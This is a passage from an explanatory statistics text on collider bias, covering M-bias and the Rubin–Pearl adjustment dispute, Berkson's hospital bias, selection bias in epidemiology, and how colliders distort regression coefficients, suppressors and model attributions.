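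The mother's age makes the opposite point. Older mothers' children were much more likely to take part, and so were daughters, but the two effects came close to multiplying and the coefficient hardly moved. An analyst who checked only whether each variable predicted participation would have expected bias for all six traits. The difficulty is that estimating δ₃ requires data on people who did not take part, which most studies lack. (Corrections that reweight a selected sample face the same difficulty, and a weighting model without interactions can miss most of the bias.)

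### The M-shaped structure

So far X and Y have caused Z themselves. In many studies they are linked to it only through separate hidden causes, here called A and B:

X ← A → Z ← B → Y.

This diagram looks like the letter M when drawn with A and B at the top, so researchers call the bias from conditioning on Z "M-bias". The path from exercise to cancer in the previous section has this shape, so conditioning on Z makes X and Y dependent.

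The resulting dependence is usually weak because it has to pass through four links. Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, derived its size for linear models in which every variable has variance 1. If a, b, c and d are the correlations along the four links, in order from X to Y, then adding Z to a regression of Y on X changes the coefficient of X from zero to

−abcd / (1 − a²b²).

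With all four links at 0.5, this is −0.0625/0.9375, or about −0.07, and the partial correlation is the same. If X and Y instead cause Z directly and each has a correlation of 0.5 with it, the partial correlation is −0.33. If only one side has a hidden cause, it is about −0.15. A common cause that has a correlation of 0.5 with both X and Y gives them a correlation of 0.25 if the analyst does not adjust for it. Direct collider bias can therefore be as large as ordinary confounding, while M-bias from links of the same strength is several times smaller.

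M-bias also shrinks quickly as the links weaken. It is −0.32 when all four links are 0.7, close to the largest common value the model allows, but −0.008 when they are 0.3 and −0.0016 when they are 0.2. Binary variables follow a similar rule. Nguyen and colleagues showed that the covariance between X and Y given Z = z is the covariance between the hidden causes A and B given z, multiplied by the effects of A on X and of B on Y. Its sign is therefore the product of the signs of those three factors. If each effect is a difference of 50 percentage points, the covariance between X and Y given z is a quarter of that between A and B.

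### The dispute between Rubin and Pearl

M-bias became central to a dispute over which variables to adjust for when estimating a treatment's effect without an experiment. The statistician Donald Rubin argued for adjusting for every variable measured before the treatment. In a randomised experiment, chance balances the treated and untreated groups on all such variables, and Rubin (2008), in *For Objective Causal Inference, Design Trumps Analysis*, held that researchers should design observational studies to approximate experiments. Omitting a variable also risks leaving a confounder uncontrolled. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum likewise saw no reason to exclude any pre-treatment variable.

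In 2008 Ian Shrier asked in a letter to the journal *Statistics in Medicine* whether propensity scores could increase bias. A propensity score is a person's estimated probability of receiving the treatment given the measured variables, and researchers use it to compare treated and untreated people with similar scores. Pearl (2008), in *Remarks on the Method of Propensity Score*, answered that they could. In the M-shaped structure, the unadjusted comparison is unbiased, but adjusting for Z introduces bias because treated and untreated groups matched on Z can differ systematically in the hidden causes. In large samples, adjusting for the propensity score gives the same bias as adjusting for the measured variables directly.

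Rubin replied in 2009 that declining to condition on some observed variables was "nonscientific ad hockery", and that M-bias was as rare as a cone balanced on its tip. Pearl (2009) responded in *Myth, Confusion, and Science in Causal Analysis* that M-bias comes from the arrows in the diagram and needs no special balance of their strengths. He granted that a pure M-shape may be rare, but argued that larger diagrams often contain one. His example came from Rubin's own work on litigation against tobacco companies, which listed seat-belt use among the variables to adjust for when estimating how smoking affects lung disease. Seat-belt use causes neither smoking nor lung disease, but it reflects a person's attitude to social norms, which may affect smoking, and their attitude to health and safety, which may affect the risk of disease. If the two attitudes are independent, adjusting for seat-belt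 use biases an otherwise unbiased estimate.

Rubin's general rule is therefore logically wrong, and the remaining disagreement is about how much harm it does in practice. Ding and Miratrix cite work by the epidemiologist Sander Greenland on two-valued variables, and a simulation study by Liu and colleagues that found little M-bias in most of its 178 scenarios. They also find that small departures from the M-shape tend to favour adjustment. If Z also causes both X and Y, it is a confounder as well as a collider, and with every link at 0.2 the bias is 0.056 without adjustment and −0.0017 with it. If the hidden causes are correlated, as the two attitudes probably are, the unadjusted comparison is already biased. With that correlation and all the links at 0.2, adjustment removes about 29% of the bias. Ding and Miratrix found likely departures in each published example of an M-shape they examined.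 In one, a mother's diabetes is a collider between her genetic risk and the family's income during her child's early years, but that income may affect whether the child later develops diabetes.

Pearl (2015), in *Comment on Ding and Miratrix*, accepted their algebra but disputed their conclusion. He compared the collider bias that adjustment creates in a pure M-shape with the confounding that a correlation between the hidden causes would produce. By his formula, the collider bias is 20% to 30% of the confounding when the correlations involved are 0.2 to 0.3, and 69% to 92% when they are 0.6 to 0.7 (his published percentages are somewhat higher). He also noted that the examples favouring adjustment used only positive correlations. Adjustment helps there because the confounding and the collider bias have opposite signs and partly cancel. When the correlations have other signs, the two biases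 reinforce each other, and Pearl saw no reason to expect this less often.

Ding and Miratrix, in *Reply to Professor Pearl’s Comment*, objected that the first comparison takes one bias from a situation where the hidden causes are independent and the other from a situation where they are correlated. They also noted that the biases reinforce each other only if two positively related hidden causes affect Z in opposite directions, or two negatively related ones affect it in the same direction. None of the published examples they had examined had this pattern. In the seat-belt example, both attitudes presumably make people more likely to wear a seat belt. Even where the pattern occurs, the harm can be modest. When every correlation has a magnitude of 0.2, their formula gives an increase in bias of about 13%, slightly less than the 17% in their reply.

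Thoemmes (2015), in *M-bias, Butterfly Bias, and Butterfly Bias with Correlated Causes*, calculated the bias for millions of combinations of link strengths, positive and negative, and counted how often adjustment changed the size of the bias by more than 0.05.

| Structure | Adjustment reduces bias | Little difference | Adjustment increases bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-shape with correlated hidden causes | 6% | 81% | 13% |
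| M-shape in which Z also causes X and Y | 62.5% | 32.5% | 5% |
| Both departures together | 50% | 41% | 9% |

When Z is not itself a confounder, adjusting for it rarely matters much, and when it does matter, it does more harm than good. When Z may be a confounder, adjustment is usually the better choice, but in the most general structure it increased bias by an average of 2.42 in the harmful cases and reduced it by an average of only 0.23 in the helpful ones. The percentages describe a grid of possible models in which every combination counts equally, so they aren't estimates of how often adjustment fails in real studies. Thoemmes recommends drawing the diagram first, but reports that he and his colleagues spent hours doing so for a study of chronic pain and depression and ended up adjusting for everything.

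The argument for adjusting for Z anyway is that M-bias is weak and Z may be a confounder. This argument does not apply to variables that X and Y affect directly, for which the bias in the example above was five times as large. The dispute is also not about prediction, since Pearl agreed that anyone who only wants to predict whether a person smokes should take seat-belt use into account.

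## Berkson's hospital patients and other selected samples

The best-known case of collider bias comes from hospital records. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, the physician and statistician Joseph Berkson (1946) considered how a researcher could use these records to test whether gallbladder disease contributes to diabetes. Researchers usually compared diabetic patients with patients who had some other complaint, and counted the patients with and without gallbladder disease in each group. These four counts make up a "fourfold table".

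Berkson began with how such a table is produced. In a laboratory, an experimenter divides unaffected animals into groups, treats one group and then counts the effects, whereas in a hospital both diseases are present before anyone forms the groups. The finished tables look the same but may need different interpretations.

Before Berkson, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1937) had warned that children in hospital with measles are a small and severely ill minority, so their death rate is a poor guide to the disease in general. Berkson made the less obvious point that two diseases independent in the population can be associated among patients because each disease brings people to hospital.

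### How admission creates an association

Suppose that gallbladder disease leads to hospital admission with probability a, diabetes with probability b and all other causes together with probability c, each independently of the others. Someone with both diseases stays out of hospital only if none of the three leads to admission, so their probability of admission is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c). The table uses a = b = 0.1 and the odds-ratio formula from the previous section.

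| | Other causes 1% | Other causes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Admission with neither disease | 1% | 10% |
| Admission with one disease | 10.9% | 19% |
| Admission with both diseases | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| Odds ratio between the diseases among patients | 0.17 | 0.75 |

When other causes of admission are rare, a patient without gallbladder disease is probably in the hospital because of diabetes, so the two diseases seem to exclude each other. More admissions for other reasons weaken this inference. Under this admission rule, f₁₁f₀₀ − f₁₀f₀₁ equals −ab(1 − c), so the association among patients is always negative. The two diseases remain independent among people outside the hospital, just as the two cats did when no paw prints were found.

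The association in Berkson's example was nevertheless positive because of the control group. According to Kraus (1954), in *The Use of Hospital Data in Studying the Association*, Berkson compared diabetic patients with patients who had refractive errors, which are faults in the eye's focusing. In an invented example, gallbladder disease affects 5% of people, regardless of their other conditions, and sends 20% of those affected to hospital. Diabetes sends 5% and refractive errors 20%. Also having gallbladder disease raises the chance of admission from 5% to 24% for a diabetic, nearly a fivefold increase, but only from 20% to 36% for someone with refractive errors, which is less than double. So about 20% of the diabetic patients have gallbladder disease, against 9% of the controls, and the odds ratio is 2.7.

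If diabetes and refractive errors were equally likely to lead to hospital admission, the two shares would match. Kraus noted that a spurious association is especially likely when admission rates differ a lot. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* (1986) later worked through the algebra with separate admission rates for the disease, the control condition and the suspected cause.

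In a study of malaria and salmonella by Krumkamp and colleagues (2016), the choice of controls reversed the association. According to the Catalog of Bias entry *Admission rate bias*, there is evidence that malaria makes salmonella infection more likely. Among children in hospital, malaria appeared protective when the researchers compared those who had salmonella with uninfected children, with an odds ratio of 0.4. When the controls were children with other bacterial infections, the odds ratio was 1.9. Many of the uninfected children were presumably in hospital because of malaria, which would make malaria unusually common among them.

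### Doubts and empirical tests

Berkson's argument applied to much of the early evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, because that evidence came from hospital patients. In a short history, Morabia and Abel (2002) count Berkson among the critics of epidemiology's findings and describe how the field later made the criticism one of its core concepts.

Kraus accepted that comparing two active diseases in a hospital was risky, although he said Berkson's assumption about how their admission rates combine was untested. But he argued that smoking was different because a smoker with lung cancer goes to hospital for the cancer, so smoking itself does not change the chance of admission and cannot create a false association.

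Kraus also considered that smoking causes other diseases that put people in hospital. In his example, 80% of people with lung cancer smoke, compared with 60% of everyone else. If the control diseases put 1.4% of smokers and 0.5% of non-smokers in hospital, then 80.8% of the controls smoke, and the association with lung cancer disappears. The error could therefore hide a real effect of smoking but not create a false one, unless smoking protected people against a control disease. The Catalog of Bias describes a later hospital study with this pattern. The study found almost no link between smoking and bladder cancer, and smoking was much more common among both its cases and its controls than in the general population.

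Autopsy samples select people by death instead of hospital admission. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a claim from the 1950s, based on autopsy data, that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated. It also presents a numerical example, constructed with the physician Willem van der Linden, in which unrelated diseases showed the same negative correlation only because they carried different risks of death.

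The argument so far is arithmetic. Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues (1978), in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*, looked for the effect in household surveys, which covered people whether or not they had been in hospital. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, reproduced two of their comparisons, each covering 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months.

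| | Respiratory disease and disease of bones or movement | Allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, everyone | 1.06 | 1.89 |
| Odds ratio, hospitalised only | 4.06 | 0.37 |
| Hospitalised, with both conditions | 5 of 17 | 1 of 13 |
| Hospitalised, with the first only | 15 of 207 | 21 of 136 |
| Hospitalised, with the second only | 18 of 184 | 27 of 127 |
| Hospitalised, with neither | 219 of 2,376 | 208 of 2,508 |

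The first comparison contradicts the independent-admission rule, which predicts a negative association among patients. About 29% of people with both conditions had been in hospital, against 7% to 10% of the others, a much larger gap than the separate rates would suggest. Sackett therefore widened the definition of the bias to cover anything that makes admission rates differ, such as symptom burden or access to care.

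The odds ratio of 4.06 depends on only five patients and has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 12. The odds ratio of 0.37 depends on only one patient, and its interval of 0.05 to 2.8 includes the population value. Sackett presented these as two examples from a larger set of analyses, so they are evidence that the bias occurs but not of its typical size.

Hospital selection does not always change the conclusion. *Quantification of Diabetes Comorbidity Risks across Life Using Nation-Wide Big Claims Data* found 123 conditions associated with diabetes among hospital inpatients. It then repeated the analysis on a wider sample of about 8.3 million people, identifying diabetics by their prescriptions, and all but one of the associations remained statistically significant. This is a lenient test, because an association can shrink a great deal in a sample that large and still be significant.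 The wider analysis also had to assume that diabetics who had not been in hospital had no other conditions, which the paper calls highly incorrect.

### Selection bias as a causal structure

Hernán and colleagues traced many kinds of selection bias to conditioning on a common effect of two variables. In their definition, one variable is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome.

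One of their examples is the exception Kraus had warned about. Suppose researchers study whether oestrogen treatment after menopause causes heart attacks, and choose many of their controls from women with hip fractures. Oestrogens protect against fractures, so few of these controls take them. Women who have had heart attacks then appear more likely to take oestrogens, even if the treatment has no effect on the heart.

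Randomisation does not prevent this bias if selection happens afterwards. In a trial of HIV treatment, side effects may make treated patients drop out, and the sickest patients in either group may stop attending. A treated patient who stays despite side effects is therefore less likely to have been very sick at the start. Among the patients who remain, the treatment can seem to prevent AIDS even if it has no effect. Selection before randomisation does not cause this bias, because a volunteer's later treatment depends only on chance.

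Hernán and colleagues proposed reserving "selection bias" for bias from conditioning on a common effect and "confounding" for bias from common causes. The Society for Epidemiologic Research (2017) notes that not all authors draw the distinction so sharply.

There is also the substantive objection that some selection bias needs no common effect. Griffith and colleagues point out that a sample can give a correct causal effect for its own members and still mislead about everyone else, if the effect varies between people. Suppose a treatment prevents ten deaths per hundred older patients and two per hundred younger ones. A randomised trial in which 80% of patients are older would find 8.4 deaths prevented per hundred, but the figure for a population in which 20% are older is 3.6. This difference arises without any false association in the trial. Hill's measles example needs no common effect either,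 since it concerns a single rate and not a relation between two variables.

*Target Trial Emulation and Bias Through Missing Eligibility Data* therefore treats collider bias and selection bias as separate sources of error. The objection is correct if "selection bias" means any error from an unrepresentative sample, but it does not weaken the structural account of how selection makes independent variables dependent.

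### Three disputed cases

Babies of mothers who smoke have a higher risk of death overall. Among low-birth-weight babies, however, those whose mothers smoked have often had a lower risk. According to the Society for Epidemiologic Research, this reversal baffled specialists for decades, until a paper proposed that collider bias explained it. Low birth weight has several causes, including smoking and serious birth defects. If a small baby's mother did not smoke, something more dangerous may have made the baby small.

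A hypothetical example shows that this can reverse the sign. Suppose 2% of babies have a serious defect, whether or not the mother smokes. Of babies with a defect, 60% are born small. Of the others, 10% are born small if the mother smokes and 5% if she does not. The risk of death is 20% with a defect and 0.5% without, and smoking raises every baby's risk by a fifth. Then 20% of non-smokers' small babies have a defect, compared with 11% of smokers' small babies. Among small babies, 43 per thousand die if the mother does not smoke and 32 per thousand if she does, even though smoking raises the risk for every baby. The reversal depends on a strong second cause of low weight that the analyst has not adjusted for, so whether collider bias explains the real data depends on how common and how lethal such causes are.

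The "obesity paradox" has a similar form. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* notes that obesity is associated with higher mortality in the population but often with lower mortality among older people and those with chronic diseases. If obesity is one cause of a disease and the other causes are more dangerous, obese patients will tend to have a less deadly form of it. But severe illness also makes people lose weight, so thinner patients would look worse off even without selection. Obese patients' extra reserves might also help them survive. The association among patients is consistent with all three explanations.

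Griffith and colleagues describe a COVID-19 example in which the estimate changed with the sample. Users of a British symptom-tracking app who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely as others to report symptoms indicating infection, after adjustment for age, sex, body mass index, diabetes and heart disease. An earlier, smaller version of the data had given an odds ratio above four. Among users who had been tested for the virus, the estimate reversed direction, with no clear evidence of an association.

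Griffith and colleagues consider selection the simplest explanation. People who take these drugs may watch their health more closely and so be more likely to use the app, and people with symptoms may be more likely to remember to report. The app's researchers tried a range of assumptions about who took part and found that selection could account for the whole association, though this doesn't prove that it did. A dry cough is a well-known side effect of ACE inhibitors, so some users may have reported a drug reaction as a symptom of infection. The direction of the selection is also uncertain, because the most seriously ill people may have been unable to use the app. *Exploring the impact of selection bias in observational studies of COVID-19*, a simulation study, likewise found that selection could distort estimates unpredictably.

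Researchers can look for the bias by changing the selection rule and checking whether the estimate changes. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* (2026) does this for obesity, diabetes and rotator cuff tears, a shoulder injury. Studies based on health records may accept only controls who have had medical imaging, and people have imaging because something is wrong. The paper compares these controls with others chosen without that requirement, and compares both groups with national figures.

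### Models trained on selected data

A predictive model learns the associations in its training data, including those that selection created. Suppose a logistic regression learns to predict diabetes from gallbladder disease, using only patients from the hospital where the odds ratio was 0.17. Its coefficient for gallbladder disease will be log 0.17, or about −1.8, so an attribution method will report gallbladder disease as evidence against diabetes, even though the two are independent in the population.

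The attribution correctly describes a model that is itself correct about the hospital's patients. Griffith and colleagues note that collider bias can even improve predictions if the people the model is used on were selected in the same way as those in the training data. A model of COVID-19 test results developed in London could work well in the north-east of England if the same kinds of people got tested there. It would do worse at predicting infection in the general population.

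In the blood-glucose example, breakfast was unrelated to diabetes in the data and became useful only alongside the glucose reading. In the hospital data, however, gallbladder disease is associated with diabetes even without another feature, so it meets the statistical association property within those data. No test that uses only the hospital's patients will reveal the problem.

Selection is a well-known cause of poor performance outside the original sample. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) cites the Epic Sepsis Model. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems, and hospitals across the United States then adopted it, but critics later found that it generalised poorly.

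### Selecting cases by a model's score

An analyst can also create the selection after training by examining only the cases a model scores highly, because the score is a common effect of the features. Downey gives an everyday example in *Jumping to Conclusions*. Height and jumping ability are uncorrelated in the general population, but a competitive volleyball player who is not tall can probably jump well.

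Let the features X and Y be independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the score be X + Y. The difference X − Y is independent of the score, so keeping only high scores leaves the spread of the difference unchanged while it reduces the variance of the score to some fraction v of its original value. The correlation between the features is then

−(1 − v) / (1 + v).

| Cases studied | v | Correlation between the features | Correlation of each feature with the score |
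|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top half | 0.36 | −0.47 | 0.52 |
| Top tenth | 0.17 | −0.71 | 0.38 |
| Top hundredth | 0.10 | −0.82 | 0.30 |

When a model simply adds its features, a common local attribution for each feature is its value minus its average. These attributions have the same correlations as the features, so in the top tenth of scores, cases with a lot of credit for X tend to have little for Y. An analyst who grouped high-risk patients by their explanations might report two types of patient, one driven by each feature, although the features are unrelated and the model gives them equal weight. An analyst who measured global importance only in the top tenth would also conclude that both features matter less, because each feature's correlation with the score falls by nearly half there.

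With many features, the effect on any one pair is small. For 100 independent features of equal weight, the correlation between any two among cases in the top tenth is about −0.008. But the correlation between one feature and the sum of the other 99 is about −0.20, so a case with an unusually high value on one feature tends to be lower on the rest.

Geneticists use this kind of selection deliberately. A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many common genetic variants on the risk of a disease. Qu and Hakonarson (2026), in *Polygenic risk scores in human genetics for study design discovery and translation*, recommend studying people who have a disease despite a low score, because something outside the score, such as a rare variant or an environmental exposure, may be responsible. This reasoning is an example of explaining away. They also warn that associations within such a group may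 have collider bias, and that researchers should not treat them as unbiased causal estimates.

### Weighting the sample back

Inverse probability weighting is meant to undo selection by counting each selected case both for itself and for similar cases that are missing. Hernán and colleagues give the example of four untreated women of similar age and immune status, three of whom drop out of a study. The probability of staying was one in four, so the remaining woman receives a weight of 4.

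Weighting each patient by 1 divided by their probability of entering the sample removes the distortion from selection. In the hospital example with rare other causes, patients with both diseases get a weight of about 5, those with one disease about 9, and those with neither 100. The weighted odds ratio is exactly 1. But because some weights are as large as 100, a few unusual patients can dominate the result in a small sample.

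Three conditions limit the method:

- Every kind of case must have some chance of entry. At the invented university, applicants with neither high ability nor wealthy parents had none, so no admitted student can stand for them.
- The analyst must have measured everything that independently predicts both selection and the outcome. Hernán and colleagues stress that the data cannot confirm this.
- The model for the probability of entry must have the right form, including any interaction between the causes.

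*Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* reports that researchers often break the last condition by using a logistic regression without interactions. If the estimated probability of entry is a function of x times a function of y, so is the weight, and both factors cancel out of the odds ratio, leaving the bias unchanged. A logistic model without an interaction term comes close to this form when entry is rare. In the hospital example, if each disease affects 10% of people, fitting that model to the entire population and weighting by the result moves the odds ratio only from 0.17 to 0.24.

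Adding the interaction fixes this, but estimating it requires data on people who never entered the hospital, and an analyst with those data could calculate the association in the population directly. Berkson made the same point in 1946, writing that any ready correction would require "data which would themselves answer the primary question" (quoted in Sackett).

Liu and colleagues aim for something more modest, an upper limit on how badly a model trained on selected data will perform in the target population. Developers often know the full distribution of a few variables there, such as age and income, and only the mean and variance of the rest. The bound is

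expected loss in the population ≤ average over the sample of (w × φ × loss),

where the loss measures the model's error on each case. The factor w is an ordinary weight for the selection variables whose distribution in the population is known. The factor φ covers the others by assuming the worst. For each combination of features and outcome, it compares how common that combination is in the group where it is most common with how common it is on average. If a combination that the model predicts badly is twice as common among disabled patients as among patients overall, its loss counts double.

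To find the remaining selection variables, the method looks for weights that make the sample's averages match the population's. Liu and colleagues tested the bound on synthetic data, on records from the All of Us research programme with simulated selection, and on real selection in MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. They report that the bound was robust and close to the true loss.

The proof requires that, given the selection variables, inclusion in the sample is independent of the features and the outcome, and that every kind of case in the population has some chance of being included. The search for selection variables assumes that they combine in a linear score, so it may miss a variable that affects selection only through an interaction. It also excludes the outcome itself as a cause of selection, so the method does not cover Berkson's example, where diabetes is both the outcome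 and a reason for going to hospital.

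## Regression coefficients when a common effect is among the predictors

A linear regression predicts the target as a weighted sum of the features, and many people read the weights, called coefficients, as importance scores. If X is the only feature, its coefficient measures how X is related to the target. With several features, the coefficient of X is the average difference in the target between cases that differ by one unit in X and agree on all the other features. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* points out that this interpretation assumes that the difference is the same at every value of the other features. If one of those other features is a common effect of X and the target, the comparison conditions on it, and the coefficient contains collider bias.

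### Deriving the coefficients

We can calculate the coefficient of X in two steps. We first predict X from the other features and keep the errors, which are the part of X that those features cannot account for. We then regress the target on the errors alone.

In the standard linear example, Z = X + Y + U, and Y is now the target. Without Z in the model, X has a coefficient of 0. With Z in the model, the best linear prediction of X from Z is Z/(2 + s²), so the error is X − Z/(2 + s²). This error has variance (1 + s²)/(2 + s²) and covariance −1/(2 + s²) with Y. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the coefficient of X, −1/(1 + s²). For Z, the best prediction from X is X itself, which leaves Y + U. That has variance 1 + s² and covariance 1 with Y, so the coefficient of Z is 1/(1 + s²). The fitted model is therefore

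predicted Y = (Z − X) / (1 + s²).

Subtracting X from Z leaves Y + U, a less noisy measurement of the target than Z, and dividing by 1 + s² accounts for the remaining noise.

| Noise variance s² | Coefficient of X, alone | Coefficient of X, with Z | Variance of Y explained by Z alone | Explained by X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.91 | 48% | 91% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.50 | 33% | 50% |
| 9 | 0 | −0.10 | 9% | 10% |

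When s² = 1, adding X raises the explained variance from 1/3 to 1/2, although X explains nothing by itself. Anyone who wants accurate predictions should keep it. (How to divide the explained half between the two features is a question for Shapley values, in the next section.)

It is a mistake to read the −0.5 as a relation between X and Y in the population. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example similar to the earlier one of age and blood pressure. If a disease marker's normal level differs between the sexes, a model corrects for this by giving sex a nonzero coefficient, even if the disease is equally common in both. A clinician who sees the coefficient may conclude that sex is related to the disease or even affects it.

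A larger sample reduces random error but does not move the coefficient of X toward zero, because with s² = 1 the true value of what the regression estimates is −0.5. The standard error of the coefficient is about 0.87/√n for n cases, so the coefficient is nearly 6 standard errors from zero with 100 cases and about 58 with 10,000. A significance test that rejects zero is correct, because X is related to Y once Z is known.

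### When the coefficient has the wrong sign

Collider bias can also reverse a real effect. Suppose training (X) raises a worker's skill (Y) by 0.5 per unit, and skill has variance 1 among workers with equal training. Employers pay for both, so pay is Z = X + Y + U, with s² = 1. Regressing skill on training alone gives the correct coefficient, 0.5.

Now add pay to the regression. For a worker with training X, we expect skill of 0.5X and pay of 1.5X. Any pay above that comes from unexpected skill or from noise, which have equal variances, so half of the excess counts as skill:

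predicted Y = 0.5X + 0.5(Z − 1.5X) = −0.25X + 0.5Z.

Among workers with the same pay, those with more training are less skilled, because their training accounts for more of their pay. An analyst who interpreted the coefficient on training as a causal effect would conclude that training is harmful.

If the true effect is b per unit instead of 0.5, the adjusted coefficient is (bs² − 1)/(1 + s²), which is negative when a positive effect is smaller than 1/s². With an effect of 0.5, the coefficient is 0 at s² = 2 and still only 0.35 at s² = 9.

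Predictive accuracy does not reveal this bias. At s² = 1, adding pay as a predictor raises the explained variance from 20% to 60% but changes the coefficient of training from the correct value to one with the wrong sign.

### Suppressor variables

In 1941, the psychologist Paul Horst described predictors that improve a regression's predictions even though they are unrelated to the outcome. He called them suppressors. For example, a written test of mechanical ability might also measure reading skill, which has no bearing on how well someone repairs engines. Adding a reading test score lets the regression subtract the part of the first score that comes from reading.

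In 1974 Anthony Conger widened the definition of a suppressor to any variable whose inclusion increases another variable's predictive value, as measured by that other variable's regression coefficient. A suppressor could now be related to the target itself. Allison (2022), in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, gives a similar definition that is common among data analysts: a suppressor is an added variable that makes another variable's coefficient larger. Tzelgov and Ben-Simon (2021), in *Mapping Statistical Suppression Situations Using Structural Equation Modeling*, use "suppression" for any case in which taking a variable into account changes an association dramatically. Read literally, that includes an ordinary confounder whose inclusion makes an association disappear.

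These definitions classify variables differently even in the standard linear example. Under Horst's definition, only X is a suppressor, because Z is related to the target. Under the version Allison describes, both are. With s² = 1, adding X raises the coefficient of Z from 1/3 to 1/2, and adding Z changes the coefficient of X from 0 to −1/2. Ludlow and Klein (2014), in *Suppressor Variables*, separate variables that researchers test as suppressors from those that turn out to act as suppressors. The distinction is useful because whether a variable acts as a suppressor depends on the rest of the model, and X does so only when Z is included.

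Martin and Haufe object that the older definitions partly contradict one another and that some make sense only for linear models. They instead use the diagram to define a suppressor as any feature connected to the target by a path that contains a collider. This definition includes features that are also related to the target in other ways, such as training in the example above.

A definition based on the diagram is useful because correlations alone cannot show whether an adjusted coefficient is misleading. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* analyses a classic example in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients die. Women die more often than men (56% against 40%) and receive the treatment more often. Treatment is thus unrelated to death, while sex is related to both treatment and death, the same pattern of correlations as for X, Y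 and Z. Adding sex to the regression gives treatment a coefficient of about −0.04, so within each sex the treated die slightly less often. The adjusted coefficient is the better guide here because sex is a common cause of treatment and death, and leaving it out had hidden the treatment's benefit.

Two effects that cancel each other can produce the same pattern. Muniz (2019), in *Statistical Evaluation of Tests for Suppression As a Case of Inconsistent Mediation*, attributes suppression either to such cancellation or to confounding that hides an effect. Suppose intelligence directly reduces workers' errors but also increases boredom, which causes errors. Intelligence may then look unrelated to errors until the analyst holds boredom fixed. The adjusted coefficient describes a real direct effect, and no common effect is involved.

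Kim (2019), in *The Causal Structure of Suppressor Variables*, used algorithms that search for causal diagrams and found that Horst's original kind of suppressor is equivalent to an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable affects a supposed cause but is otherwise unconnected with the outcome, so researchers can use it to estimate the supposed cause's effect. Psychological measurement textbooks advised including suppressors in a regression, while writers on causal inference advised leaving instruments out. Kim resolves the conflict by separating prediction from causal explanation.

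The standard linear example shows why both were right. Z has no effect on Y, since the arrow runs from Y to Z. But with s² = 1, regressing Y on Z alone gives Z a coefficient of 1/3. Adding X improves the prediction but moves the coefficient of Z to 1/2, further from the true effect of zero. Using X as an instrument for Z gives the correct effect, because X's covariance with Y divided by its covariance with Z is 0/1 = 0.

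### The Table 2 fallacy

In many epidemiological papers, the second table lists the coefficients of every variable in a regression. In 2013 Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland coined the term "Table 2 fallacy" for reading each coefficient as an effect. As *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains, a single model adjusts every variable for all the others, but the right adjustment for one variable may be wrong for another.

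Suppose researchers want to know how blood pressure affects artery damage. In this invented example, body weight, inherited risk and the noise terms are independent, each with variance 1, and

pressure = weight + inherited risk + noise

damage = 0.3 × pressure + 0.2 × weight + 0.5 × inherited risk + noise.

A regression with all three predictors recovers the coefficients 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The 0.3 is the whole effect of blood pressure, but the 0.2 is only part of the effect of weight, because weight also acts through blood pressure. The total effect of weight is 0.5.

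If the researchers have not measured inherited risk, the coefficients become 0.55 for blood pressure and −0.05 for weight. Blood pressure is a common effect of weight and inherited risk, so among people with equal blood pressure, the heavier ones tend to have less inherited risk, which makes weight look slightly protective. (The estimate for blood pressure is also wrong, because of ordinary confounding.) *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* warns of this kind of bias in the coefficients of confounders, and *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* says those coefficients are not worth reporting. *Reflection on modern methods* says that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model.

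The dispute over OpenSAFELY, a 2020 study of characteristics associated with death from COVID-19, shows how hard it is to prevent readers from misreading coefficients as causal effects. Critics objected that the paper invited causal readings of many coefficients from a single model, and its authors replied that they had made no causal claims. A list of features ranked by their coefficients in a predictive model has the same structure, because the model adjusts each feature for all the others, whatever their causal roles.

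### Good and bad controls

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Carlos Cinelli, Andrew Forney and Judea Pearl, 2020) gives rules for choosing which variables to adjust for. A good control blocks a misleading path between a cause and an outcome without opening another or blocking part of the effect. The table compares this advice with what prediction requires.

| The candidate variable is | To estimate the total effect of X on Y | To predict Y when X is known |
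|---|---|---|
| A common cause of X and Y | Include it | Include it |
| A cause of Y only | Optional, but usually makes the estimate more precise | Include it |
| A cause of X only | Leave it out, since it reduces precision and can increase existing confounding | Helps only if X and Y share an unmeasured cause |
| A step between X and Y | Leave it out, since it removes part of the effect | Include it |
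| A common effect of X and Y | Leave it out | Include it |

A machine-learning model trained for accuracy follows the last column, so its coefficients routinely adjust for variables that would be bad controls.

Sometimes an estimate is biased whether or not the regression includes a particular variable. Suppose an economist studying how education affects wages has no measure of innate ability and uses a later test score instead. Education and ability both affect the score, so adjusting for it opens the path education → score ← ability → wages. But if ability also affects how much education people get, it still confounds the estimate when the score is left out. *A Generalized Back-Door Criterion for Linear Regression* (2025) lists other ways to identify a total effect, including instrumental variables and methods designed for imperfect proxies.

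### Brain imaging and activation patterns

Neuroscientists met the problem when they began to treat regression weights as maps of the brain. A decoding model might use electrical signals from dozens of sensors to predict which hand a person imagines moving. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed that a sensor with a large weight in such a model may pick up no activity related to the movement. They warned that a surgeon relying on a map of the weights might cut in the wrong place.

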